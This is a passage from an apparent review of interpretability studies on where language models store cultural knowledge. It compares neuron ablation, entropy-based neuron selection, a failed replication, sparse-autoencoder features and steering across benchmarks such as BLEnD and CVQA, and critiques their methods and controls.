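The two sets of modules differ in type and depth as well as in their link to culture. The culture-rich set consists of seven MLP modules from layers 7 to 14, while the other set is mostly attention modules, with some MLPs from deep layers. Researchers often link MLPs in the earlier and middle layers to stored facts of every kind, so training them might damage knowledge of chemistry or football just as much. The experiment didn't test this, because it measured performance only on the two cultural quizzes and the two training tasks.

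Culture-general neurons are also a small minority in the modules that supposedly specialise in them. The module with the most has 785 among its 15,360 MLP neurons, or about 5%, so training it also changes the other 95%. A stricter experiment would update the same seven modules twice, once with the culture-general neurons frozen and once with an equal number of other neurons frozen. If freezing the culture-general neurons preserved the cultural scores and freezing the others didn't, the loss would have much more to do with those neurons than with the layers they are in.

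## Is it cultural knowledge or fluency in the language?

Switching off the culture-general neurons lowered English multiple-choice scores far more than scores on short answers in local languages, but those two tests differ in format as well as language. To measure the effect of language alone, researchers have to ask the same questions in several languages.

Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, did this with BLEnD's short-answer questions. They used the questions about the US, China, Spain, Indonesia, South Korea, Iran and West Java. BLEnD already has English and local-language versions of these, and GPT-4o translated the US questions into the other six languages. A model can therefore answer questions about China in both Chinese and English, and matching questions about the US in both languages too. Claude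 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, got these scores:

| | Questions about the US | Questions about China |
|---|---|---|
| Asked in English | 83 | 70 |
| Asked in Chinese | 82 | 76 |

If Claude were simply worse at Chinese, both scores in the bottom row would be lower. If it simply knew less about China, both scores in the right-hand column would be lower. Comparing how much Chinese helps on each set of questions removes both effects:

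(76 − 70) − (82 − 83) = 7

So Claude gains about 7 points when the language matches the culture. This is weak evidence by itself. Each score comes from roughly 500 questions, so the standard error of the gain is about 3.7 points if the four scores are independent. The averages over eight models are more convincing. The models scored 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English on questions about China, and 15.7 points higher in Indonesian than in English on questions about Indonesia. Ying and colleagues call this "Cultural-Linguistic Synergy".

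Llama-3-8B did better on the questions about China in Chinese than in English, although its Chinese is clearly weaker. It solved 77.1% of a set of school maths problems in English and 60.2% in Chinese, and scored 64.4% in English and 54.5% in Chinese on a general knowledge test. Better command of the local language therefore can't explain the result. More likely, models learn some facts about China from Chinese text and recall them more easily in Chinese.

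The marking may also contribute. People in China wrote their answers in Chinese, and annotators translated them into English. GPT-4o translated the American answers into Chinese. So when the language and culture don't match, the list of accepted answers is a translation, and a model can lose a point by writing "dumplings" where the list has "jiaozi". Such losses would make matching look helpful even if a model knew the same facts in both languages. Four researchers checked a sample of 100 translated questions and gave nearly all full marks, but Ying and colleagues describe no such check of the accepted answers.

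Scores still depend on the culture being tested when the language stays the same. Seven of the eight models did better on questions about the US than about Spain when both were in Spanish. The gap was 16 points for Llama-3-8B but about one point for GPT-4o and Claude. Weak Spanish would have lowered both scores, so Llama's gap probably reflects uneven knowledge of the two countries.

Myung and colleagues found that asking questions in the local language helps only when models handle that language well. Models did better in Spanish and Chinese than in English on questions about the matching countries, but worse in Azerbaijani, Sundanese and Amharic. Later results from Ying and colleagues are consistent with this. Using Persian for questions about Iran lowered the average score by about one point, which they attribute to models with little or no Persian training. The two models they examined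 more closely gained nothing from Sundanese.

The English version is therefore a fairer test of what a model knows for Amharic, but for Indonesian the Indonesian version is fairer, and an English test probably underestimates the model's knowledge.

Some of GPT-4's rejected answers in BLEnD show poor command of the language. It answered some Azerbaijani questions in Turkish. About 18% of the replies that people examined for North Korea were unnatural because they used words found only in South Korea. Choosing the North Korean word, like choosing the right level of politeness, takes both fluency and cultural knowledge.

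### Knowledge that needs a cue

BLEnD's questions name the country, but Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when the language is the only clue to the country. When asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, GPT-4o answered orange, as an American might, but it correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

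The researchers tested seven models in English, French, Russian, Turkish and Bengali. Each question had two options, one American and one from a country where people speak the language. For example, the model might have to say whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". They measured what they call the explicit–implicit localization gap. For Turkish, it is

gap = P(Turkish answer, given "I live in Turkey" and the question in English) − P(Turkish answer, given only the question in Turkish)

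The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 for Aya-8B in Bengali. Smaller models tended to have wider gaps. The gap was 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model and 22 for the 27-billion-parameter one.

In this formula, the first prompt both adds a cue and switches to English, so Aya's 68 points could partly reflect weak Bengali. But the missing cue seems to matter more. When the researchers put a single word before the local-language question, such as the name of a local dish or currency, the gap shrank dramatically in every model and language. One word can't improve a model's Bengali, although it might help the model pick the option that looks less American.

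The American questions are even better evidence, because language can't be the obstacle. When asked in English, Gemma-2-9B chose the American answer 60% of the time if the user didn't mention living in the US and 90% if they did, a gap of 30 percentage points that is about the same as for French.

Much of the gap comes from questions that have no right answer until the model knows where the user lives. This table gives the share of local answers for Gemma-2-9B, where blind guessing would earn 50%:

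| Type of question | Without a cue (%) | With a cue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43 | 100 |
| First names | 61 | 91 |
| Cultural questions written by OpenAI's o1 | 56 | 79 |
| CulturalBench | 75 | 86 |

On CulturalBench, which asks about customs, the cue adds only 11 points. It adds 57 on the questions about cities, but without the cue these can have more than one reasonable answer, since a Turkish speaker could reasonably live in Berlin. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions without the cue, which seems sensible. So the study is good evidence that models often assume the wrong country, as they did with the Portuguese questions that didn't name Portugal. It is weaker evidence of how much they know, since choosing Sergey over George for someone in Russia takes only surface-level knowledge.

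Veselovsky and colleagues also looked for the cue inside Gemma-2-9B by copying the model's activations for the last token of one prompt into its run on another. At about layers 23 to 30, activations copied from a Russian question could make the model choose the Russian answer to an English question. Activations from a prompt that stated the country had a stronger effect at the same layers. The language of a question may therefore act as a weaker version of the cue given by stating the country.

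They then averaged the model's activations separately for English prompts that named a country and English prompts that didn't, and added the difference to its activations while it answered in other languages. The share of local answers rose from 55% to 78% for Russia and from 56% to 70% for Turkey, but only from 62% to 66% for Bangladesh. So a difference computed only from English prompts can change which culture the model assumes when it answers in Russian.

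With two options, such a signal might only push the model away from the American one. The researchers raised this possibility about a vector averaged over several cultures, but the vector still helped when they offered options from different countries.

### Telling culture neurons from language neurons

Ying and colleagues looked for neurons that could explain why matching language and culture helps. In two small models, they recorded the five most active MLP neurons in each layer while the model wrote its answer. They then compared the Chinese and English versions of each question:

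share = neurons recorded only for the Chinese version / all neurons recorded for the Chinese version

Where matching had improved the scores, this share was generally higher for questions about China than for questions about the US. The same held for most of the other languages. Spanish was an exception, which the researchers attributed to its similarity to English.

However, the active neurons depend on the words of the answer. If a model gives different answers about China in Chinese and in English, different neurons will be active even if none of them have to do with culture. Comparing only the questions that received the same answer in both languages would remove this problem. The researchers also didn't switch off the Chinese-only neurons to see whether the benefit of using Chinese disappeared.

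Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, did use ablation. They began with an existing method for finding language-specific neurons called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. It counts a neuron as active on a token if its value is above zero. For each neuron, it records the share of tokens in each language on which the neuron is active, and divides these shares by their total so that they add up to 1. The entropy of the results p₁, p₂, … is

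H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

A low value means that the neuron's activity is concentrated in one or a few languages. Suppose there are only three languages, and a neuron is active on 40% of Danish tokens, 5% of English ones and 5% of Chinese ones. Dividing by the total gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so

H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.64

A neuron active on 40% of tokens in all three languages has an entropy of 1.10, the highest possible value for three languages. The method selects the 1% of MLP neurons with the lowest entropy. It also requires a minimum level of activity in at least one language, because a neuron active on 4%, 0.5% and 0.5% of tokens would also have an entropy of 0.64 despite rarely being active.

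CAPE, the cultural counterpart of LAPE, uses the same formula with cultures in place of languages. Namazifard and Galke computed LAPE on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia articles per language, and CAPE on 10 million tokens per culture from a collection they call MUREL. They then took the neurons specific to Danish culture and excluded any that were also specific to the Danish language. They did the same for the other cultures, and call the remaining neurons pure culture neurons.

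MUREL combines 69 datasets for six cultures: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. It includes proverbs, idioms, poetry, slang, polite requests and dialect. It also contains survey items rewritten as statements, such as "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" ("family is important in my life"). The original item also allowed the answer "unwichtig" ("unimportant"), and the researchers treat each answer as a separate cultural statement. If both versions went into the data, these sentences are examples of German, but they don't show whether Germans value family.

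Each culture's texts are very likely in its own language, though Namazifard and Galke never say so. They label the cultures with language codes and pair each culture with one language, and their survey example is in German. If Danish culture appears only in Danish, a neuron that responds to Danish will look like a neuron for Danish culture, and only the subtraction can separate the two.

The subtraction can miss some language neurons. Suppose the neuron in the example is active on 40%, 5% and 5% of tokens in the cultural texts, but on 35%, 10% and 5% in Wikipedia. Its CAPE is 0.64 and its LAPE is 0.80. With a cut-off of 0.70 for both, it would count as a pure culture neuron, even though on Wikipedia it is three and a half times as active in Danish as in English.

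The two collections also differ in style. A neuron that responds to informal Danish would be active on slang and dialogue but rarely on encyclopaedia articles, so it too could be mistaken for a cultural neuron. Comparing Danish Wikipedia articles about Danish customs with ones about chemistry would avoid this, because they have the same language and style but different subjects.

### What the pure neurons seemed to do

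Namazifard and Galke studied four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were pure, meaning they weren't also specific to the matching language. Both language and culture neurons were mostly in the upper layers, although Llama-2 also had a smaller cluster near the bottom.

The researchers measured the effect of ablation with perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text:

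perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(actual next token))

A model that gives every actual token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If its predictions get worse and the probability falls to one eighth, perplexity rises to 8.

Switching off one culture's neurons raised perplexity mainly on that culture's texts, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off only the pure neurons produced 76.3% of the increase seen when all the culture neurons were off. Namazifard and Galke argue that this is more than the pure neurons' share of the culture neurons (56.7%) would suggest. But the comparison isn't exact, because the 56.7% is an average over four models and the 76.3% seems to describe one.

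Perplexity is also a poor way to separate culture from language. A model that has become worse at Danish will predict Danish recipes and football reports badly, as well as Danish proverbs. The study would be more persuasive if the same ablation had left perplexity on ordinary Danish text unchanged.

The researchers found no neuron in every culture's pure set, and concluded that cultural representations are highly specific. But the method makes this finding almost inevitable, because CAPE keeps only the neurons with the lowest entropy. A neuron equally active on all six cultures has the maximum entropy, ln 6, or about 1.79. There could therefore be many culture-general neurons of the kind Yamamoto and colleagues describe that CAPE doesn't select.

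According to the preprint's abstract, culture neurons can be adjusted independently of language neurons. In the version published in December 2025, Namazifard and Galke Poech (2025) changed this to "largely independently", which fits the evidence better.

### The replication

Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the LAPE and CAPE analyses on Gemma-3-12B, one of the four original models, following the published code.

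| | Language neurons | Culture neurons | Pure culture neurons | Share that is pure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 914 | 412 | 60 | 15 |
| German | 1,087 | 477 | 80 | 17 |
| English | 773 | 1,059 | 644 | 61 |
| Persian | 1,115 | 718 | 264 | 37 |
| Russian | 1,157 | 810 | 221 | 27 |
| Chinese | 2,440 | 3,897 | 2,462 | 63 |

They conclude that the method failed to separate culture from language, citing the small numbers for Danish and German. Across all six cultures, though, 3,731 of the 7,373 culture neurons (51%) are pure, which is not far from the original average of 56.7%. But the cultures differ widely, and most of the pure neurons are Chinese or English. If each culture counts equally, the average is 37%.

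The counts may partly depend on which languages are compared. *Isolating Culture Neurons* includes three Germanic languages, and *Language Arithmetics* (2025) finds that related languages share some language neurons. A neuron active in both Danish and German has a higher entropy than one active only in Chinese, so it is less likely to be selected. Chinese has no close relative among the six languages, which could help explain why it has more than nine times as many culture neurons as Danish.

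The ablation results are more damaging than the counts. Switching off the language neurons, or the full sets of culture neurons, raised perplexity most on the matching texts, as in the original. Switching off only the pure neurons barely changed perplexity on any text. Scores on BLEnD, CulturalBench and NormAd did not change significantly when any of the three groups was switched off. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of the supposed culture neurons are really language neurons.

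The Danish set has only 60 neurons, so a small effect is unsurprising. The pure Chinese set, with 2,462, is a better test. The researchers' own gradient-based method found a similar number of neurons specific to China in the same model, 2,667. Switching those off lowered BLEnD scores more for China than for any other place, while switching off the pure Chinese set made no significant difference. The comparison is imperfect because the gradient method selected neurons using English BLEnD questions, while CAPE used MUREL's texts. But it does show that the pure Chinese neurons contribute little when a model answers English questions about life in China.

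Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree:

- **Model version.** Namazifard and Galke used the base version of Gemma-3-12B. Yamamoto and colleagues used the version with instruction training, to match their other experiments.
- **Settings.** Yamamoto and colleagues mention the length of the input texts as one possible difference.
- **Measure.** The original study used only perplexity, while the replication added quiz scores.

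The choice of measure can't fully explain the disagreement, because the replication also measured perplexity and found little effect from the pure neurons. Instruction training might explain it, and running the same code on the base version would test this directly. Until someone does that, the replication is a good reason to doubt that the method works reliably, but it doesn't show that the original figures are wrong. It also covers only one of the four models.

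Each method is consistent about where its neurons lie. In the replication, the pure Chinese neurons again lay mainly in deep layers, whereas the gradient method's neurons lie in shallow to middle layers. Yamamoto and colleagues connect this difference with recent evidence that models convert text from any language into a shared form in their early layers, work with its meaning in the middle layers, and convert it back into a particular language near the end. On this account, neurons in the deep layers would mostly affect word choice. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that the CAPE neurons respond to strings of tokens that are typical of a culture's texts.

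Averaging over every token is another problem because it favours language over culture. All the words in a Danish wedding speech are Danish, but only a few of them have anything to do with Danish weddings. CAPE also ignores negative values, which can carry information too.

### What can English questions rule out?

Yamamoto and colleagues used only English tests, apart from BLEnD's short-answer questions. Myung and colleagues had published BLEnD's original multiple-choice items only in English because translating the options would have taken more work, so no version in another language was available.

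Asking every question in English helps separate cultural knowledge from fluency. If switching off the neurons associated with South Korea lowers scores on English questions about the country, a loss of Korean can't explain the drop, except where the options include an occasional Korean word. A loss of English wouldn't explain why scores fell most on questions about South Korea either.

The links between countries also count against a purely linguistic explanation. Switching off the neurons for Spain affected the UK at least as much as Mexico. The UK's average rank was 3.2, compared with its usual 8.5, while Mexico's was 4.3. If these neurons mainly handled Spanish, switching them off should have affected Mexico much more than the UK.

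But a test in English measures only what a model can recall in English, which may leave out much of what it has learned about Indonesia. The mythology test asked for names in English, so it could have missed a Finnish god that a model can name only in Finnish. Likewise, the 2,462 Chinese neurons in the replication might help the model answer questions about China in Chinese, but the English benchmarks would not show this.

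Scores also fell on the short-answer questions in local languages, but this doesn't show whether the ablation damaged cultural knowledge or fluency, because all the control benchmarks were in English. If the ablation had slightly damaged a model's Persian, its answers about Iran would have got worse even if it had lost no cultural knowledge. A control in Persian, such as a reading exercise about an invented person, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

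A better experiment would combine ablation with the design that Ying and colleagues used. For a group of supposed Chinese culture neurons, the possible results would be easy to distinguish:

| If the neurons carry... | China, asked in English | China, asked in Chinese | US, asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese language | Little change | Falls | Falls |
| Knowledge of China, whatever the language | Falls | Falls | Little change |
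| Knowledge of China that the model can reach only in Chinese | Little change | Falls | Little change |

In the replication, turning off the pure Chinese neurons changed little in English, which fits both the top and bottom rows. The neurons from the gradient method fit the middle row so far, but nobody has reported how turning them off affects answers to questions about the US asked in Chinese. Ying and colleagues already have the necessary questions for China and Iran, which MUREL also covers.

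## Do other ways of looking inside models agree?

The studies of culture neurons assume that a neuron is a sensible unit to switch off. It may not be, because models seem to use the same neuron for several unrelated concepts, which researchers call superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than neurons, and the concepts can share neurons because few of them come up in any one text.

Suppose a model has only two neurons and stores three concepts as directions: tea as (1, 0), tennis as (−0.5, 0.87) and tax law as (−0.5, −0.87). Setting the first neuron to zero deletes tea but also distorts tennis and tax law. If real neurons are like this, switching off thousands of them removes a lot of information besides what the model stores about culture.

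A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate concepts. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite one of the model's vectors, h, as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_Kd_K + b

Each direction d belongs to one feature, and the activation a, which can't be negative, measures how strongly that feature is present. Training typically minimises

|h − reconstruction|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_K)

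The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second penalises using many features at once. In the example, a successful autoencoder would learn three features and describe a text about tennis with just one, so a researcher could remove tennis and leave tea alone. The autoencoders in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) have tens of thousands of features, but only hundreds are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature responds to one recognisable thing, and they check this by reading the texts that activate it most.

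### Ten features at layer 23

Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026), in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied ready-made autoencoders to Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They combined BLEnD and NormAd with two international opinion surveys to get 1,500 questions for each of 14 countries and regions. Each feature then received two scores for each culture:

specificity = mean activation for this culture − mean activation for the others

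injection effect = mean activation with the culture named − mean activation on the same questions without it

They treat a feature as cultural if both scores are high. For example, feature 7016 in layer 20 is much more active for China than for anywhere else.

To check whether the features depended on wording, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite each question in five ways. The top features overlapped more between rewordings of one question than between unrelated statements about different cultures. The researchers also compared ordinary questions with fill-in-the-blank versions. Before about layer 19, the format affected the top features more than the culture did, and after that the culture had more effect. In the last layers, the top five features for a culture had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.25 across the two formats, compared with less than 0.10 between cultures. Jaccard similarity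 is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of five with a similarity of 0.25 share two features.

Zou and colleagues conclude that the features capture abstract cultural meaning, but their tests don't establish this. The sample rewordings and fill-in-the-blank questions all keep the country's name, so a feature that only detected the word "Mexico" would score high on both measures and pass both checks. Replacing the name with a hint, such as a city or a currency, would be a better test.

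They then removed the features' directions from the model's vectors. If u is a direction scaled to length 1, the new vector is

x′ = x − (x · u)u

At layer 23 of Gemma-2-9B, removing the top ten features lowered accuracy on cultural multiple-choice questions from about 0.57 to 0.31. Guessing among four options would score 0.25, so the model lost 81% of its above-chance accuracy. By comparison, switching off the 8,087 culture-general neurons in Gemma-3-12B caused a 67% loss on BLEnD.

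Those ten features clearly matter for these questions, but the whole effect could come from Gemma failing to identify the country in the question. BLEnD's wrong options mostly come from other countries, so a model that can't identify the country should score close to 25%. The reading exercises that Yamamoto and colleagues used as a filter would show whether Gemma can still distinguish countries without the ten features.

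Removing ten random features made little difference, but this is a weak control. Zou and colleagues found that random features have activations close to zero, so there is almost nothing to remove. Ten equally active features with no link to culture would be a fairer comparison.

They also report no results on non-cultural tasks, which they would need to support the claim in their abstract that removing the features "selectively degrades" performance on cultural tasks. The model might have become worse at multiple choice in general.

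The layer where ablation does the most harm also differs between the models. In Llama, it is layer 4. The researchers say that features in early layers mostly reflect wording and format. The Llama result therefore looks more like the loss of a name than of cultural knowledge.

### Adding features instead of removing them

Researchers can also steer a model, which means adding a chosen direction to its vectors while it runs. Zou and colleagues used only 50 labelled examples per culture to build a direction for each one, adding features that help with that culture's questions and subtracting features that distract. The table averages the scores they report for eight cultures.

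| Mean accuracy (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60.3 | 53.4 |
| Cultural prompt | 64.6 | 59.3 |
| Steering with non-cultural features | 60.5 | 55.5 |
| Steering with cultural features | 65.0 | 61.6 |

Steering with cultural features improves both models, but for Llama it is no better than a prompt. The paper's averages for Llama are 66% with steering and 63% with a prompt, but they don't match the scores for the individual cultures.

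Zou and colleagues had to tune the steering strength for each culture, and they acknowledge that too much steering makes the text less fluent. They also note that their material is mostly English, that surveys simplify culture, and that an autoencoder can lose information or split one concept into several features.

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, used steering for open-ended writing. They collected 4,334 statements about 22 countries, roughly half from an existing dataset and half written by GPT-4.1. They ranked features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's activation reveals about the country:

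I = Σ P(a, c) log [P(a, c) / (P(a)P(c))]

Here a is the activation and c is the country. If the two are unrelated, I is zero.

Many of the selected features are easy to recognise. One responds to olives and olive oil and is active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. Another responds to tea and is active for 18 of the 22 countries. These features show that the model has surface-level knowledge, such as associating Greece with olives, but not that it knows when a Greek host would serve them.

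The steering results are better evidence of the knowledge stored in the models. Khanuja and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B without naming the country in the prompt, then compared its writing with unsteered answers to prompts that included "I am from" and the country. Two AI judges rated the steered text more culturally faithful in 48% of comparisons and the unsteered text in 24%. For rare cultural details, the figures were 53% and 17%. A steering vector is unlikely to supply the name of an obscure Thai dish, so if the details are correct, they were probably already stored in the model.

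However, AI judges may reward an invented festival for being rare. For each country, the researchers also used the smallest steering strength that beat the prompt's score, which favours steering unless they chose the strength using separate prompts. Steering didn't work everywhere. It won 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand but only 5 for Egypt, where it lost 11. When the prompt also named Egypt, steering won 13 and lost 5.

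### Features that predict but don't control

A feature can be active whenever a model gives a certain kind of answer but have little influence on that answer. Arif and colleagues found an example while looking for features that predict whether a model will reject a false norm in the prompt.

In Qwen-3.5-27B, the best single feature had an AUROC of at least 0.83 from layer 34 onwards. This means that the feature is more active in a randomly chosen case where the model rejects the norm than in one where it doesn't at least 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But switching the feature off left the share of rejections at 46.2%, and switching it on raised the share only to 49.5%.

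At almost every layer, the autoencoders for Llama and Gemma made copying errors that were larger than the differences between prompts. Features can therefore miss part of what distinguishes two cultural questions, even if each feature is easier to interpret than a neuron.

### Photographs from 25 cultural groups

*Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) also studies neurons, but in models that read images as well as text. Its benchmark, CVQA, has multiple-choice questions about photographs, such as one showing tilgul, an Indian sweet made from sesame and jaggery. CVQA labels each question with a country and a language, and the researchers combined some labels to get 25 groups. They used the English version of every question.

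They recorded how often each MLP neuron was active on about half of the questions and used the rest for testing. For each group, they then chose 1% of the neurons in one of four ways:

- **Frequency:** the neurons most often active for the group.
- **Entropy:** the most active neurons from a shortlist whose activity is concentrated in few groups. This adapts the method that Namazifard and Galke used.
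- **Difference from the mean:** the neurons whose activity for the group is furthest from their average across groups.
- **Margin:** the neurons with the largest gap between their top group and the runner-up. The researchers call this ConAct.

The last two measures can give different results. Suppose a neuron is active on 30% of tokens for Egypt, 29% for Ethiopia and 5% for each of the other 23 groups. Its average is about 7%, so its rate for Egypt is 23 points above average, but its margin over Ethiopia is only one point.

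In the table, the first number is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the group whose neurons the researchers switched off. The second is the average change for the other groups.

| Model | Frequency | Entropy | Difference from the mean | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +1.0 / +1.1 | +0.6 / +0.6 | −4.6 / −1.3 | −5.5 / −0.6 |
| Pangea-7B | +1.0 / +0.9 | −0.7 / −0.4 | −4.2 / −1.3 | −4.3 / −0.7 |
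| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −2.5 / −2.7 | −4.4 / −4.4 | −1.5 / −0.5 | −1.4 / −0.6 |

Switching off random neurons changed accuracy by about one point or less. The margin method worked best in Qwen and Pangea, where it lowered accuracy several times as much for the intended group as for the others. In LLaVA, the entropy method lowered accuracy the most, but it did so equally for every group.

Zhao and colleagues didn't test the models on non-cultural tasks either. The other groups are a partial control, because their questions have the same format and language. A model that had become worse at English or multiple choice would have lost points on all 25 groups. But this control can't show whether the neurons carry cultural knowledge or help the model recognise a landscape, a style of building or the script on a street sign.

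The effects are also small. Qwen's typical accuracy is about 60%, so a fall of 5.5 points is about 16% of its above-chance performance. Most groups have only 100 to 200 test questions, so the results for any one group are unreliable. When the researchers split India by language, switching off the neurons for the Marathi group raised accuracy on that group's questions by 4 points, or four questions out of 101.

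### Having the model describe its own vectors

*Entangled in Representations* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses patching, which means copying a vector from one run of a model into another. It doesn't switch anything off or train an autoencoder. Its method, CultureScope, is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name by Zhang and colleagues.

The model first answers an open question, for example naming Zakynthos as a popular holiday spot in Greece. The researchers add up the vectors for the main words of the answer and put the sum in place of a single word in a second prompt, which asks for related cultural knowledge. The model then lists concepts, and the researchers discard those that have little to do with the original question.

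They use the lists to measure cultural flattening, meaning that a model represents one culture through its knowledge of another. After removing concepts that appear for every country, they compute

F(Ethiopia → US) = weighted share of Ethiopia's concepts that also appear for the US

Neighbouring countries tended to overlap in both directions. Iran, the US and China often appeared as sources for other countries' concepts. Yu and colleagues suggest that models may represent less-documented cultures, such as Ethiopia's and Algeria's, through better-documented ones.

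The score can produce this pattern even without flattening. If a model lists four equally weighted concepts for Ethiopia and 30 for the US, and three appear on both lists, the score is 0.75 from Ethiopia to the US and 0.10 in the other direction, so the country with the longer list looks like the dominant source. Some overlap is also correct, because people in different countries eat the same foods and play the same sports. The overlap between people's own answers in BLEnD would provide a baseline.

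The models' answers show little sign of flattening. When Llama-3.1-8B answered questions with wrong options from other countries, it chose the option from a country with a widely documented language 19% of the time, and each of the other wrong options 18% of the time. Yu and colleagues found a stronger bias in the model's attention, which favoured Western options when the model answered wrongly. But attention shows where a model takes information from, and that information could count against an option as well as for it.

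### Where the studies place culture

| Study | What the researchers change | Where they find cultural information | How they score the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamamoto and colleagues | MLP and attention neurons, set to zero | Shallow to middle layers | Four cultural and three control benchmarks |
| Namazifard and Galke | MLP neurons, set to zero | Mostly upper layers | Perplexity on each culture's texts |
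| Floro and Benedetto | Links inside two or three attention heads | Layers 7–16 | Strength of the tie between an identity and an item |
| Arif and colleagues | Attention to a stated norm | Layers 12–15 of 32 in Llama, 18–23 of 48 in Gemma | Share of advice that fits the true norm |
| Chelombitko and colleagues | Vectors swapped between cultures | Last quarter of the layers | Preference for one culture's name over another's |
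| Zou and colleagues | Up to ten features, removed | Layers 22–26 of 42 in Gemma, layer 4 in Llama | Accuracy on cultural questions |
| Zhao and colleagues | MLP neurons, set to zero | Mostly the first layer and layers 6–8 of 28 in Qwen | Accuracy on the same group and on others |
| Yu and colleagues | Answer vectors, copied into a second prompt | No particular layer | Overlap between countries' concepts |
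| Khanuja and colleagues | Features, strengthened in all layers | Names in early layers, cuisine and institutions in late ones | AI judges' preferences |

Layer numbers from different models are hard to compare, but several studies used the same model, Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. In this model, the heads that tie an identity to an item are in layers 11 to 16. Removing features does the most harm in layers 22 to 26. Veselovsky and colleagues could change which country the model assumed by copying activations at about layers 23 to 30. Features for cuisine and institutions appear mainly from layer 33 on.

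These results would fit a sequence in which the model connects the relevant words, identifies a country and then adds details. The last step is the least certain, because the evidence for it comes from automatic descriptions of features rather than an intervention. Khanuja and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify a statement's country well above chance at every layer, so this information isn't limited to one stage. The order is less clear in Llama-3.1-8B, where the results involve layer 4, layers 7 and 8, layers 12 to 15 and the last quarter of the layers.

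The results disagree partly because researchers switch off different things. A neuron adds to a token's vector at its own layer, whereas a feature describes what the vector has accumulated by a given layer. If a neuron writes a fact into the vector at layer 10 and the model uses it at layer 25, ablating neurons will point to layer 10, but removing features could point to any layer in between. The shallow neurons that Yamamoto and colleagues found are therefore compatible with a peak at layer 23 for features.

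The way researchers select neurons also affects where they find them. With the same LLaVA model and questions, the difference-from-the-mean method selected neurons mainly from layers 15 to 24, while the margin method selected relatively more from layers 0 to 6. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports a similar problem with language neurons in 17 models. It found some language-specific structure in most models, but which language stood out, and how clearly, depended on how importance was measured.

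Other findings appear to disagree but address different questions. Zou and colleagues call cultural knowledge "decoupled", while *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that cultural values are entangled, with links that resemble those in human surveys. Both could be true, because the first claim is about telling countries apart and the second is about telling values apart. Chelombitko and colleagues similarly say that their own results and those of Yu and colleagues could both hold. One study attributes bias to overlap between cultures inside the model and the other to a failure at the output, and a model could have both problems.

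The studies agree most on country-specific effects. Yamamoto et al. and Zhao et al. both found neurons whose removal hurts performance on one culture more than on others, though they used different benchmarks, models and selection methods. Both also got poor results when they chose neurons by the entropy of their activity, so the failed replication of Namazifard and Galke's method is less likely to be due only to its settings.

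In several of the studies, related countries also share neurons, features or concepts, but these results are not fully independent because Yamamoto and colleagues, Zou and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues all used BLEnD, in which neighbouring countries often have the same answers. The olive feature is better evidence because it came from different material, although it may reflect only that people often mention olives when writing about the Mediterranean.

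## What can ablation across several benchmarks show, and what can it not?

Yamamoto and colleagues used only BLEnD to choose their culture-general neurons, but switching these neurons off also lowered scores on other cultural benchmarks, while most control scores fell much less. They conclude that the neurons represent cultural understanding in a broad sense. This conclusion assumes that the different benchmarks draw on something in common.

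However, ablating a set of neurons could lower scores on several benchmarks even if the benchmarks don't depend on a shared mechanism, because different neurons in the set could matter for each one. The list for Gemma-3-12B has more than 8,000 neurons, which could hold thousands of separate associations that several benchmarks happen to test. The model might still have no general way of working out how people in a given country would behave.

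### What else could cause the same pattern?

The neurons may also serve a function that isn't specifically cultural. Under every explanation in the table, ablating them would lower scores on several cultural benchmarks at once, so only results on other tests can distinguish between the explanations.

| If the neurons serve... | Scores should also fall on... | Existing control | What it leaves open |
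|---|---|---|---|
| A cultural mechanism | Nothing outside culture | All the controls together | Whether non-cultural facts survive |
| Factual recall in general | Quizzes about chemistry, football or rivers | CommonsenseQA, in part | Most of its questions need few such facts |
| English multiple choice | Any English test with options | CommonsenseQA and BLEnD's short answers | Skill at matching a country with a listed answer |
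| Reading country names | Any text where the country matters | The CountryRC reading exercises | Using the name to reach facts outside the text |
| No particular function (general damage) | Every test, and fragile ones most | QNLI, MRPC and random neurons | Whether other busy neurons would do as much harm |

General skill at English multiple choice is the easiest explanation to reject, because every model lost a larger share of its above-chance score on CulturalBench than on CommonsenseQA. A narrower skill at matching countries with listed answers could still explain the results, since CommonsenseQA rarely requires it.

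The reading exercises suggest that the neurons do more than register country names. But those exercises only require the model to copy a name from the passage, while a question about British snacks requires it to use the name to recall something it learned in training. Neurons that help with this recall could pass the filter without storing any information about Britain.

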